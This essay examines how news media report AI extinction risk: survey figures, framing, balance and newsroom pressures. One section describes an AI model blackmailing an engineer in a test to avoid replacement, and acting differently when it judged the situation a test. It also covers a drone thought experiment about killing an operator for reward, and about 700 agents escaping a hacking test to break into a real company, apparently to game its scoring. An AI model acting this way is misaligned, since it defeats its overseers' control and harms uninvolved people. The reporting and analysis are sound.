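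> Tech chiefs say AI will soon beat almost everyone at almost everything. The average expert expects slower progress.

### What a percentage needs

A probability of extinction doesn't mean much unless the reader knows what event it covers, by when, on what condition, and whose estimate it is. Hubinger gave his own probability that AI will kill all humans within ten years, but he stated no condition.

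The time period is the easiest part of a risk estimate to leave out. CBS News omitted it from its headline. The BBC kept "within the next decade" in its opening sentence, and Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) reproduced that sentence. The period matters because, if the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would be about 4% over the four years to 2030. On the same assumption, Hubinger's ten-year figure would have to be about 23% for the *Los Angeles Times* summary to be right.

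Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity can mislead when reported without the period they cover. Common Dreams reports that he has put the chance at 10–20%, but gives no period. When *The Guardian* reported the same range in December 2024, it was for the next three decades. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a single decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate". He seems to have become more worried, since a 10% chance in each of three decades adds up to 27%, but a reader who saw only the percentages could conclude that his view was unchanged or that he had become less worried. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) also printed his caveat, "Nobody knows how to estimate it", which belongs next to the number in any report.

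Reports can just as easily make the predicted event seem smaller or larger than it is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030. The survey's examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A single hurricane can cause losses that large, so the result isn't necessarily worse than Hubinger's estimate, even though it sounds much worse. According to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and experienced forecasters, asked how likely AI is to cause the death of at least 10% of the world's population. That would be more than 800 million people, and a hurried reader could mistake the 10% for the probability.

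The conditions attached to a forecast matter most when reporting on the most pessimistic researchers. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the condition in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Suppose someone is 95% sure that a superintelligence would kill everyone, but thinks there is only a 20% chance that anybody will build one. That person's overall estimate of the chance that a superintelligence will kill everyone is 19%. A presenter who quotes the 95% without the "if" presents a warning about building superintelligence as a prediction that everyone will almost certainly die.

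Survey questions can contain conditions too. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked people at a Harvard talk by Soares how likely extinction or something similarly bad would be if AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Before the talk, the median answer fell in the 40–60% band. AI researchers who answered a nearly identical question in 2023, without that condition, gave a median of 5%. The condition may explain part of the gap. The audience may also have differed from the researchers because they had chosen to attend a talk about a book on human extinction.

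When a guest offers a p(doom), an interviewer can ask what "doom" means and by when it would happen. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published interviews that autumn with 12 current and former employees of the big AI companies. SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* relays two of their estimates of human extinction: at least 10% from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, and about the odds of a coin toss from Geoffrey Irving, who used to work there. It gives no date for either. Palisade also says the group isn't representative, because it found people through its own contacts and those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview. A headline such as "AI insiders put extinction at 10 to 50 per cent" would not tell readers that the estimates have no date or that the group isn't representative.

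### "The median view" on Washington State television

TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, interviewed Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for its programme *The Impact*. Scher said the median view among AI researchers in a well-known survey was roughly "a 10% chance that this technology kills us all if we keep building it". TVW named the survey's organiser, AI Impacts, so anyone can check his claim.

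Katja Grace, who leads the survey for AI Impacts, asks respondents about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That is broader than "kills us all" because it includes a future in which people survive but have lost all say in what happens to them. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she wanted to include scenarios that effectively end humanity even if some people survive. She concedes that nobody can tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead.

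The survey's question also leaves out Scher's condition. This matters less, because AI can harm people only if someone builds it. But a researcher who expects governments to step in would give a lower answer to the survey's question than to Scher's version.

The 10% figure is right for one edition of the survey and only partly right for the one before. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2023 edition, which 2,778 researchers took. Each received one of three versions of the question, chosen at random.

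| Cause of extinction or similar disempowerment (2023) | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

These answers are inconsistent. Losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could end in extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined, yet the median estimate for it was twice as high. Different people answered each version of the question, and naming a cause probably made the danger easier to picture. A reporter could therefore accurately quote either 5% or 10% from the same survey.

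The higher figure has circulated more widely. In March 2023 Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote in *The New York Times* that a survey had asked over 700 researchers about AI risk and that half of them put the chance of extinction, or similar disempowerment, at 10% or more. They were using the 2022 edition, which 738 people took, but the 10% came from only the 162 who answered the question about control. Another 149 answered the general question, and their median was 5%. AI Impacts correctly points out that people who receive a question at random are a fair sample of the whole group, but that doesn't justify giving the higher of two results with the headcount for the entire survey.

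AI Impacts published the newest edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. The median answer to the general question had risen to 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. Scher's number matches that median. But the researchers answered in December 2024, so a reporter who writes that they "now" believe this is describing opinions from a year and a half before the Hugging Face attack.

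Researchers' median estimate of the chance of extinction doubled in a year, but it would be misleading to report that their fear had doubled. The median rose so much mostly because people answer in round numbers. In 2023, across all three versions of the question, about 47% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%. In 2024, 51% did, which was enough to move the median from one round number to the next. The mean for the general question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

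### Median, mean and response rate

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, so at least half of the group gave that number or more. The mean, which most people call the average, is the sum of the answers divided by how many there are. If five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 10%, 25% and 55%, the median is 10%, but the mean is 18.2% because the highest answer pulls it up. These five answers are invented, but they closely resemble the real results. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that in the 2024 survey, a quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1% or lower and a quarter put it at 25% or higher.

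News writers often confuse the mean with the median. IT Brew (2024) reported with relief that experts gave an "average estimate" of 5% for human extinction, and IFLScience called the same figure the "mean prediction". It was the median. The mean was 18%, so the mistake made researchers look less worried than they were. Calling 18% "the typical view" would overstate their worry, since well over half of them gave a lower number.

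Some mistakes start before a journalist is involved. Grace and colleagues write in one place that 51% of the people who received the question about control put the chance at "greater than 10%", and in another that they put it at "at least" 10%. Only the second can be right, because if more than half had answered above 10%, the median would have been above 10% too. IFLScience quoted the incorrect version. AI Impacts also calls its 2024 survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, on a page that lists a bigger one from 2023.

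The response rate, or the share of invited people who took part, was 15% in 2023 and about 10% in 2024, when AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses. A low rate is a problem if the people who answer differ from those who don't, for instance because worried researchers are more eager to talk about extinction.

AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the topic in its 2023 invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and by paying respondents. It also has some evidence that worried people didn't produce the result. In 2023, respondents who said they had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median answer, 5%, as everybody else. This is less reassuring about researchers who may have stayed out because they dislike the survey. AI Impacts let people who declined the 2024 survey explain why, but only 12 did,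 and two of them said they didn't want to help causes they disagreed with.

The survey probably also underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, as Portfolio notes, because they now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample. A report that uses the survey to describe what "the people building AI" think, in Coxon's phrase, is mostly describing researchers outside those companies.

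Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that critics also think framing a survey this way promotes the idea of an existential threat. Half of the respondents in 2023 saw questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any about extinction. But wording can change answers enormously. In a study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI were nearly a million times lower when they first saw the odds of other unlikely events, such as death by lightning. Grace doubts that the same would happen with AI researchers, who work with numbers and whose answers don't cluster near zero, but nobody seems to have tested this.

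In a 2022 study, AI specialists put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3%, while superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%. Both groups were asked only about extinction by a fixed date, so their figures should be somewhat lower than those from AI Impacts, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Hanania concludes from figures like these that the field can't agree on anything. Reporters who cite "experts" should at least identify which ones.

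For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers put the survey question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The models learned from text that repeats the published figures, so their agreement with human researchers isn't independent support for the estimate.

TVW's viewers could have had a version of Scher's remark that takes about 15 seconds to read aloud:

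In a 2024 survey, half of the AI researchers who answered saw at least a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity or leave it permanently powerless. A quarter of respondents put the chance at 1% or less.

Scher's statement leaves out the response rate, which a written report has room to include. Scher was speaking from memory in an interview, and got the number, the survey and the word "median" right. Many writers have got at least one of these wrong even with the paper open.

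### A drone that never flew

A test shows what an AI system did in a particular situation set up by the testers. They decided what to tell the system, what it could access and which choices it had. If a news report leaves those decisions out, readers can't tell what the testers found, or whether anyone ran a test at all.

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a drone that had learned to destroy missile sites. He said the drone earned points for each site it destroyed, but a human operator could veto a strike, so it killed the operator. When its trainers began to deduct points for killing the operator, it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it.

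The society published a summary that presented the story as a simulated test. Vice ran it under the headline "AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test". The Air Force then denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken. He had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. Vice rewrote its headline, but the story had already spread worldwide.

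Reporters repeated the society's account accurately, and Hamilton's job made him an unusually credible source. But a real test would have had a date, a written report and named software, and reporters could have held the story until someone provided those details.

The thought experiment does illustrate something. Like the robot with the ladder, the imaginary drone collects its reward in a way nobody intended. It is evidence of what a colonel found plausible, though, and not of anything a drone has done. An accurate report would have been much less exciting:

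An Air Force colonel described an imaginary drone that kills its operator for vetoing its targets. The Air Force says it has never run such a test.

### A blackmail threat in a fictional office

Two years later, a real test led to a similar headline. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card, a document describing the model's abilities and the tests Anthropic had run on it. In one test, Anthropic's staff had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company. They let it read emails implying that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. They also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

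The model often threatened to reveal the affair. It did so in 84% of runs when the emails described its replacement as more capable but with the same values.

TechCrunch ran the headline "Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline". The article explained that the company in the test was fictional, but someone who saw only the headline would think the model had threatened real engineers. The headline also leaves out that, according to the system card, Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When the model had more choices, it strongly preferred milder methods, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge.

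The 84% is therefore the share of runs in one version of one invented story. It isn't the chance that a chatbot will blackmail the person using it. A better sentence would be:

> In a fictional scenario that left it no choice except blackmail or being replaced, Anthropic's new model usually tried blackmail.

Testers set a trap on purpose in such experiments, which sceptics sometimes treat as grounds for dismissing the results. Carmakers likewise drive cars into walls on purpose, because waiting for rare accidents is a poor way to find out what happens in one. A month later, Anthropic published a follow-up in which models from several other companies also resorted to blackmail. In the same study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in about 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was probably in a test. So the artificial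 setting may have reduced the behaviour rather than caused it, although what a model writes about its situation isn't a reliable guide to why it acts. Anthropic also said that it knew of no such case in real use. A reporter with room for a second paragraph should include both facts.

### A real break-in during a test

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is hard to describe because it was both a test and a real attack. OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could hack, in what should have been an isolated environment, and Hugging Face had no part in the test.

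OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate how the agents had behaved. According to SMARTmania's summary of their findings, about 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and get around the scoring. In its report, METR described this motive only as what the evidence seemed to show.

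The Los Angeles Times told its readers that 700 agents had "hacked into a rival company to solve a problem". The number is right, and the reporter made it clear that the break-in was real. But Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets, and calling it a rival invites readers to suspect industrial espionage. "To solve a problem" also leaves out the test, and with it the most interesting finding, which is that the agents were after the scoring system. Readers may also picture 700 different AIs, when an agent is usually one of many running copies of the same model. The sentence could have read:

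> During a hacking test, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

Reports can just as easily make the incident sound smaller than it was. Anyone who has learned from the drone and the blackmail test to be suspicious of the word "test" may assume that OpenAI had built a pretend Hugging Face, or that the company had agreed to play the victim. Insider.gr prevents this by adding that the OpenAI researchers who ran the test didn't know about the breach. A presenter who shortens the story to "a simulated attack" would be telling listeners that no company had been hacked. That is as wrong as saying that a model blackmailed a real engineer, and it could do more harm, because the people who run other companies' servers need to know that the breach happened.

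TVW's report, which included Scher's loose version of the survey, distinguished real-world incidents from test results. TVW said that some models had broken containment "to hack into real companies", while others had tried to blackmail "fictional supervisors" in controlled simulations.

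## Which storylines do news organisations use for AI risk, and why?

A reporter who gets every number in the Hugging Face story right must still decide what to put first. Here are two accurate ways to begin it:

> About 700 AI agents escaped from a test in July and broke into another company's servers. Researchers have long warned that people could lose control of such systems. More than 1,000 AI company employees have signed a petition calling for a way to slow AI development.

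OpenAI failed to contain a hacking test in July, and the software broke into an uninvolved company's servers. An ethics researcher in San Diego who wants tougher regulation compares OpenAI to someone who lets a rabid dog off the leash in a dog park.

A frame is the choice of what a report makes prominent, which suggests what the problem is, who caused it and what should be done. If a report presents AI agents as the cause, the danger is AI that people can't control, and the obvious response is to slow down. If it presents a careless company as the cause, the obvious response is to regulate companies. Both frames are fair, but a headline has room for only one, while a long article could include both.

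Sociologists use "frame" more broadly, for the mental patterns that help people make sense of events. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) applies this sociological theory to AI. It describes "framing contests", in which groups promote rival frames. A frame spreads when it fits what people have experienced or what they want. In one of the paper's examples, the recycling industry struggled in the decades after the Second World War with the term "resource recovery", which covered both recycling and burning waste. The industry's supporters got people to talk about "resource recovery and recycling" instead, which made the advantages of recycling easier to see, and the industry grew rapidly.

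The phrase "AI risk" covers both racial bias in a mortgage algorithm and human extinction. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) finds that news coverage mentioned "AI risks" and "AI dangers" without specifying them more often after the chatbot's release than before.

One tactic in framing contests is to discredit a movement by focusing on its most extreme members. Another is to avoid repeating an opponent's claim, which is why an interviewee shouldn't say the word "cult".

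### The recurrent storylines

The oldest storyline, in which machines turn on people, comes from films. Readers recognise it immediately when a report mentions or pictures the Terminator or HAL 9000. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) found that *The New York Times* associated AI with science fiction most strongly in the early 1990s. Between 2010 and 2015, "doomsday" was among the keywords most closely tied to the newspaper's AI coverage, along with "driverless vehicles" and "e-learning".

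Nielsen, who then directed the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, wrote in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that many computer scientists consider news coverage of AI relentlessly negative and obsessed with "killer robots". People who worry about superintelligence have a different reason to dislike it. Films need a villain, so their machines hate people or become conscious, as in Geiger's account of Skynet on KPBS. The argument that superintelligence is dangerous does not depend on either. But the image will be hard to replace. Anthis and colleagues think that decades of such films have helped to fix the idea of AI as humanlike, and that it may not be feasible to stop people from seeing it that way.

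Other reports are about the people who worry. The reporter visits Berkeley, meets someone who has put off surgery or given up on a pension, and presents the belief as a personal trait. Shakeel Hashim, who writes the newsletter Transformer, told Daniel Filan in the autumn 2024 podcast interview *Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism* that he thinks many fellow journalists regard extinction risk as one of those "kooky interesting ideas" that some people hold.

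Filan had noticed that magazine profiles of people such as Katja Grace are often sympathetic and treat their subjects as sincere and fairly rational, but that other news coverage takes no account of them. He compared this with coverage of Christian dispensationalists, who expect the second coming of Christ. Newspapers profile them, but no columnist asks which presidential candidate would bring it about sooner. Filan was willing to bet that *The New York Times* hadn't run a big column in the past month on whether Kamala Harris or Donald Trump would be better at preventing an AI catastrophe. Such a column appeared a few days after the recording.

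A profile of a believer can be good journalism, since readers reasonably want to know who is making an alarming claim and how they live. But it can't show whether the claim is true, and a reporter who has spent a week on details such as surgery and dating apps may have no space left for the argument.

A third kind of report treats the warnings as marketing. A company that says its product might end civilisation is also saying that the product is extremely powerful, which appeals to investors. Anthis and colleagues point out that critics can use this frame to dismiss a claim in a few words, and that it may be especially effective after scandals such as Theranos, a blood-testing company that exaggerated what its technology could do. Hashim considers journalists' suspicion justified, because technologists have so often promised to change the world and failed. But he thinks most people in the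 industry who say they expect human-level AI soon are sincere.

The marketing explanation fits some of the warnings badly. Coxon, for example, gave up his shares before he criticised his employer. The explanation is more plausible for a chief executive who is raising money, though he may be both frightened and glad of the publicity, and neither motive shows whether he is right.

A warning about AI can also promote it by accident. Anthis and colleagues describe how "superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" may lose its second half as people repeat it, leaving a message that excites investors. Their best-known example is Sam Altman, who has called Eliezer Yudkowsky critical to the decision to start OpenAI, even though Yudkowsky had spent years arguing that such a company might kill everyone. Anthis and colleagues offer this as a plausible mechanism and didn't measure how often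 it happens.

Business and political reporters often write about AI as a race between companies or countries. *An Industry-Led Debate*, by Brennen, Nielsen and their co-authors, found that right-leaning British outlets emphasised economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones emphasised ethics and discrimination. Nielsen also cites research on coverage in Britain, China and India from 2011 to 2022, which found that each country's debate about AI reflected its own priorities and fears.

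Campaigners for a pause have good reason to object to the race storyline, because slowing down in a race sounds like losing, but they use it too. Coxon accused two companies of "racing", and one protest group is called Stop the AI Race. Politicians who say "race" usually mean that their country should go faster, while protesters mean that everyone should stop. Reporters who use the word without quotation marks can easily adopt one of these views unawares. They would be clearer if they said what the companies are doing, such as releasing models before outside testers have finished with them, and who thinks there is a prize for being first.

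### Two camps, and whether that is false balance

Local audiences probably most often see AI risk presented as a dispute between people who are frightened and people who are not. The AP's widely syndicated September story, for example, had "debate" in its headline.

People's positions on AI risk don't all fit into two camps. *We need to understand the effect of narratives about generative AI* (Gilardi, Kasirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) proposes four narratives. According to the University of Stuttgart's summary, *What are the dominant narratives about generative AI?* (2024), one is that future systems could escape human control, with potentially catastrophic results. Another, effective accelerationism, is that the risks are minimal and the benefits of fast development outweigh them. A third focuses on harms that are already happening, and the fourth is an attempt to balance the different risks.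 Geiger doesn't fit comfortably into either of the usual two camps, since he doubts the extinction scenarios but also distrusts the companies' safety culture.

Critics of two-sided reporting often call it false balance: giving two positions equal weight when the evidence or expert opinion isn't equally divided. The standard example is a television debate between a climate scientist and someone who denies that people are warming the planet. Viewers see one person on each side and assume that scientists are evenly divided, when nearly all of them agree.

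AI experts are divided about the risk. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the lowest quarter of estimates were 1% or less and the highest quarter were 25% or more, so a programme that interviews one person from each group is reporting a real disagreement. Expert opinion is also weaker evidence here than it is on climate, because climate scientists have temperature records and nobody has observed a superintelligence. A producer who dropped either the sceptic or the worried guest because the other side had won the argument would be misleading the audience.

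The choice of guests is one way the balance can still be false. If a station books somebody who is 95% sure of doom and somebody who thinks the whole idea is absurd, viewers will assume that researchers hold one view or the other. At least half of those in the survey gave an answer between 1% and 25%, which neither guest would represent.

The choice of question also matters, because experts who disagree about extinction may agree on narrower points. Hubinger and the sceptics all think today's models are unlikely to kill everybody. If a presenter stages a debate on that question, the guests will either agree or change the subject without saying so. The same goes for a debate about whether any company has a proven method of controlling a superintelligence. Hubinger has said Anthropic doesn't have one yet, and a guest who thinks such a machine is decades away has little reason to claim that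 somebody already knows how to control it.

A presenter can deal with both problems by asking what the guests agree on before asking where they differ. That takes perhaps 30 seconds and shows viewers which part of the argument is in dispute.

### Too much alarm, or too little?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, believes that the press has helped a well-funded minority frighten the public. *Publications*, an annotated list of her work, says that mass media play a key role in promoting "AI doomers". In her account, donors linked to effective altruism spent half a billion dollars on an "AI existential risk" ecosystem. The organisations they funded produced open letters, experts and quotes, which journalists passed on, and by the end of 2023, which she named "the year of AI panic", politicians were considering extreme regulation. She distinguishes "AI panic marketing" (her example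 is Altman) from "panic-as-a-business" (her examples are Yudkowsky and the technology critic Tristan Harris).

Weiss-Blatt's best evidence is a 2023 *Wired* report that many signatories of an open letter that had set off talk of an AI apocalypse weren't especially worried about one. She commented that professors with other concerns had lent their credibility to people who were then interviewed about extinction, so that "the fringe becomes mainstream". A reporter can avoid this by asking signatories why they signed. But her point doesn't apply to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023, which named extinction, so its signatories knew they were endorsing that concern.

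The money is weaker evidence. The half-billion figure is roughly right, and the funding helps explain why there are so many spokespeople, but it doesn't show that they are wrong or that journalists believed them. Some of Weiss-Blatt's work also has institutional backing, including a 2024 report on the "AI technopanic" that she co-wrote for the Abundance Institute, a Utah think tank that promotes new technology.

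People in AI safety tend to make the opposite complaint, that the press treats a serious claim as an eccentric one. Hashim told Filan that most journalists "just don't buy it". He wants them to treat human-level AI as a hypothetical even if they remain unconvinced, and to report on it as they would on other possibilities. They could examine, for example, what would happen to the economy, elections or the climate if it arrived in two years. He also thinks there are good reasons to expect the companies to succeed, and a reporter who disagrees may see less point in covering the hypothetical.

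Both complaints are partly about quantity, and researchers have tried to measure it.

### What researchers have counted

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is the closest thing to a count of extinction coverage. The researchers collected English-language articles about AI from national news outlets in 27 countries and used a language model, GPT-4o, to find the ones that reported harm and sort the harms into categories. Their second 2025 paper, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used different categories and covered only six countries.

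| Study | Material | Period | Extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and Horvitz | Over 8,000 paragraphs on AI or robots in *The New York Times* | 1986–2016 | 231 mentions of loss of control |
| Brennen and Nielsen | Six mainstream British outlets | Eight months, published 2018 | No share among the main findings |
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | 16,312 articles reporting harm from AI | January 2022–October 2024 | 7.24% |
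| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | 12,385 articles reporting harm from AI | January 2022–October 2024 | No separate category |
| Anthis and colleagues | 371,312 newspaper articles, 1.39 million tweets, 57 interviews | 2018–2024 | Maps topics rather than sorting articles |

The 7.24% is a share of the articles that reported some harm, and comes to about 1,180 articles. The team collected 42,853 articles about AI in total, so fewer than 3% of them mentioned an existential risk. The category also includes loss of control and AI that acts against human interests, so the share for extinction alone must be smaller. Half of the articles on harm (50.6%) covered risks to society, mainly economic risks and deception, and a third covered legal problems such as privacy and discrimination. Of the six categories the team reported, only environmental damage (1.86%) received less attention than existential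 risk.

Those figures cover the whole of Weiss-Blatt's year of panic, and they are hard to reconcile with the claim that the press talks about little except doom. But they don't refute her, because an average over nearly three years can hide a few weeks of intense coverage, and a count gives a front-page story the same weight as a paragraph on page 20. The figures don't prove Hashim's point either, because an article that mentions extinction may mock the idea rather than take it seriously.

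The count is also rough. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, mostly because of paywalls and missing pages. When they checked GPT-4o against 1,060 harms that two of them had sorted by hand, it had put 14.6% in a plainly wrong category. They kept only categories in which the model had found at least 70% of the examples, so it could have missed up to 30% of the mentions of existential risk. The articles also stop in October 2024, before the campaign for a prohibition, the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation, so the 7% figure is not a reliable description of the news in 2026.

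In the six-country study, the category closest to extinction is "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which appeared in 20% of American articles on harm. That category also includes problems such as a chatbot whose guardrails are easy to break, so comparing the two papers' figures does not show that extinction coverage is nearly three times as common in the United States as elsewhere.

Politics seems to affect which AI dangers outlets cover. Across the 27 countries, existential risks appeared in 9.1% of articles on harm from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% from left-leaning ones. In the American part of the six-country study, right-leaning outlets tended to write about AI that could wipe out humanity, while left-leaning outlets focused, within the same category, on systems that don't work reliably. However, the right-leaning group contributed only about 460 articles, and Allaham and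 colleagues took their political labels from a single ratings website. European and Middle Eastern outlets covered existential risks most (9.0% in Europe), and African outlets covered them least.

The older studies show that worry about AI isn't new but used to be rarer. Fast and Horvitz paid three online workers to read each paragraph and mark the hopes and fears it expressed. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout the 30 years. The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled after the 1980s, but it started at almost zero. Only 231 paragraphs, fewer than 3% of the total, were marked as mentioning it. Some of those are probably errors, because a paragraph counted even if only one of the three workers marked it. When Fast and Horvitz checked the method on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs were about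 something else.

British coverage of AI in 2018 was mostly about products. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018) reports that nearly 60% of articles were about things companies were selling or announcing, including running shoes and sex robots. Twelve per cent mentioned Elon Musk, but some of these may have been about his car business rather than his warnings about AI, so the figure doesn't measure coverage of extinction risk. The press release says that a third of articles were "based on" industry sources, whereas Nielsen, whose institute did the research, says that a third of the *sources* came from industry, which is a different claim.

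Nielsen concludes that coverage has been led by industry and generally positive, and he cites a review of 30 studies with similar findings. Most of that work predates today's chatbots. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* reports that words signalling a warning made up a much larger share of coverage after ChatGPT's release, which the researchers interpret as a shift towards caution and perhaps alarmism. Nielsen's conclusion may therefore have been accurate for 2018 but out of date a few years later.

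Anthis and colleagues collected the most text, but for a different purpose. Their software grouped words that appear in similar contexts, and the researchers then labelled each group. One group from Twitter, labelled "existential risk", includes words such as "take over", "destroy" and "wipe out". The closest groups from newspapers are "dystopia", which contains mostly science fiction terms, and "x-risk campaigns", which includes both "doomsday" and "autonomous weapons". That fits the complaint that newspapers confuse superintelligence with films and military drones, although the researchers chose the labels themselves and published only some of the groups. One of the AI professionals they interviewed said that when he hears a word like "catastrophic", "I switch off completely".

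Gilardi and colleagues describe four narratives but don't measure how much coverage each one gets, so their article isn't evidence that a quarter of the news is about extinction. A medical research database classifies the article as editorial and opinion. The Hertie School's *Understanding the impact of narratives about generative AI* reports that Gilardi and colleagues want other researchers to test such narratives and find out whose interests the narratives serve.

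### Why newsrooms reach for the same stories

Very few reporters cover AI full time. Hashim has estimated that there were about 20 in the world, with another 100 or so covering it part time. Newsrooms have probably added more since the events of 2026, but his earlier estimate gives some idea of how few there were while the storylines were forming. He told Filan that the main cause was news organisations' lack of money. An AI desk also takes time to build, and existing AI reporters couldn't keep up with everything they wanted to write about. Most of them worked for technology sites or large national papers. The British researchers had also blamed cuts to science and technology reporting in 2018.

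When a big AI story breaks, it often goes to a reporter who normally covers something else, and that reporter's usual beat affects the coverage. A business reporter is likely to focus on competition between companies, and a political reporter on which party benefits. Nielsen cites Canadian researchers who found that the press there covered AI more as business than as science. Feature writers have more time, but their editors will want characters, so a feature is more likely to follow a man who has postponed brain surgery than to explain a paper about reward functions.

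Reporters on deadline tend to use a storyline that already exists. In the day and a half that the AP took to report Amodei's warning, a reporter can call one worried expert and one sceptic and describe a debate. Working out which of their claims conflict takes longer and requires knowing what each of them left out. Disagreement also makes livelier television, so producers have little reason to look for two people who mostly agree.

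Pictures are another factor, because nobody can photograph a superintelligence or a loss of control that hasn't happened. Readers instantly recognise a still from *The Terminator*, while the more honest alternatives are dull. For example, the Reuters Institute illustrated Nielsen's article on hype with a photograph of the head of a trade association giving a speech. A photograph of the people in the story, such as a researcher who has just resigned or the staff of a company that has been hacked, would be accurate without being dull.

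These pressures can operate even when nobody is biased or lazy. They also explain why the two opposite complaints can each be right about particular reports. The same newsroom may run an alarming headline because it will attract readers, and later an amused profile because another editor finds the subject eccentric.

The problem remains after the boom in AI coverage. *The AI stories we tell* (2026) describes a Reuters Institute event where speakers discussed the remaining gaps in the media's account of AI, including in how journalists explain and investigate it.

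### Who trains the reporters, and who pays?

If newsrooms mainly lack money, one remedy is to pay for more reporters. Tarbell, a nonprofit where Hashim was grants director, runs a fellowship that teaches early-career journalists about AI and reporting, then places them in newsrooms. In 2025 the fellowship offered $50,000 and nine months at outlets such as *Time*, *The Guardian* and Bloomberg. Tarbell also supports experienced journalists who want to learn about AI, and its grants pay for investigations that newsrooms couldn't otherwise afford, on subjects such as the harms AI causes and how companies lobby.

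The fellowship addresses the causes Hashim described. A fellow who has met a dozen specialists knows whom to call on a Sunday afternoon. Fellows also have time to learn the difference between a test and an attack before writing about either.

Hashim told Filan what the programmes were meant to do but gave no evidence of results, such as better-informed readers. Counting fellows and published articles wouldn't provide that evidence either, since good candidates might have become AI reporters anyway. A better test would compare articles by fellows with articles by their colleagues on the same events. The people checking the definitions, numbers and quotations wouldn't know which articles the fellows had written.

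Science media centres instead help existing reporters by finding them an expert before the deadline. The New Zealand centre's surveys about scientists' careers don't show whether the resulting stories are more accurate, and a centre's usefulness on superintelligence is limited by its list of experts. If it sends every question about AI to the nearest computer science department, reporters will get the same mix of guests that local stations found for themselves in September.

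The main objection to paying journalists directly is that some donors who fund AI safety also fund reporting on it. For example, the Long-Term Future Fund, a charity that supports work on AI safety, helped to pay for the podcast episode in which Hashim discussed the state of AI journalism. Donors can influence coverage by choosing whom to train, even if they don't approve articles. Tarbell wants AI covered "with the seriousness we think it deserves", and a journalist who thinks it deserves less may not apply or may not get in.

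The influence may be limited because fellows work for editors who can reject or rewrite their articles, and because many of the subjects Tarbell offers to fund, such as harm from existing products, would interest people who consider extinction a distraction. Refusing the money wouldn't make coverage neutral, since it would leave more of the reporting to business reporters working from company announcements, a pattern the British researchers found in 2018.

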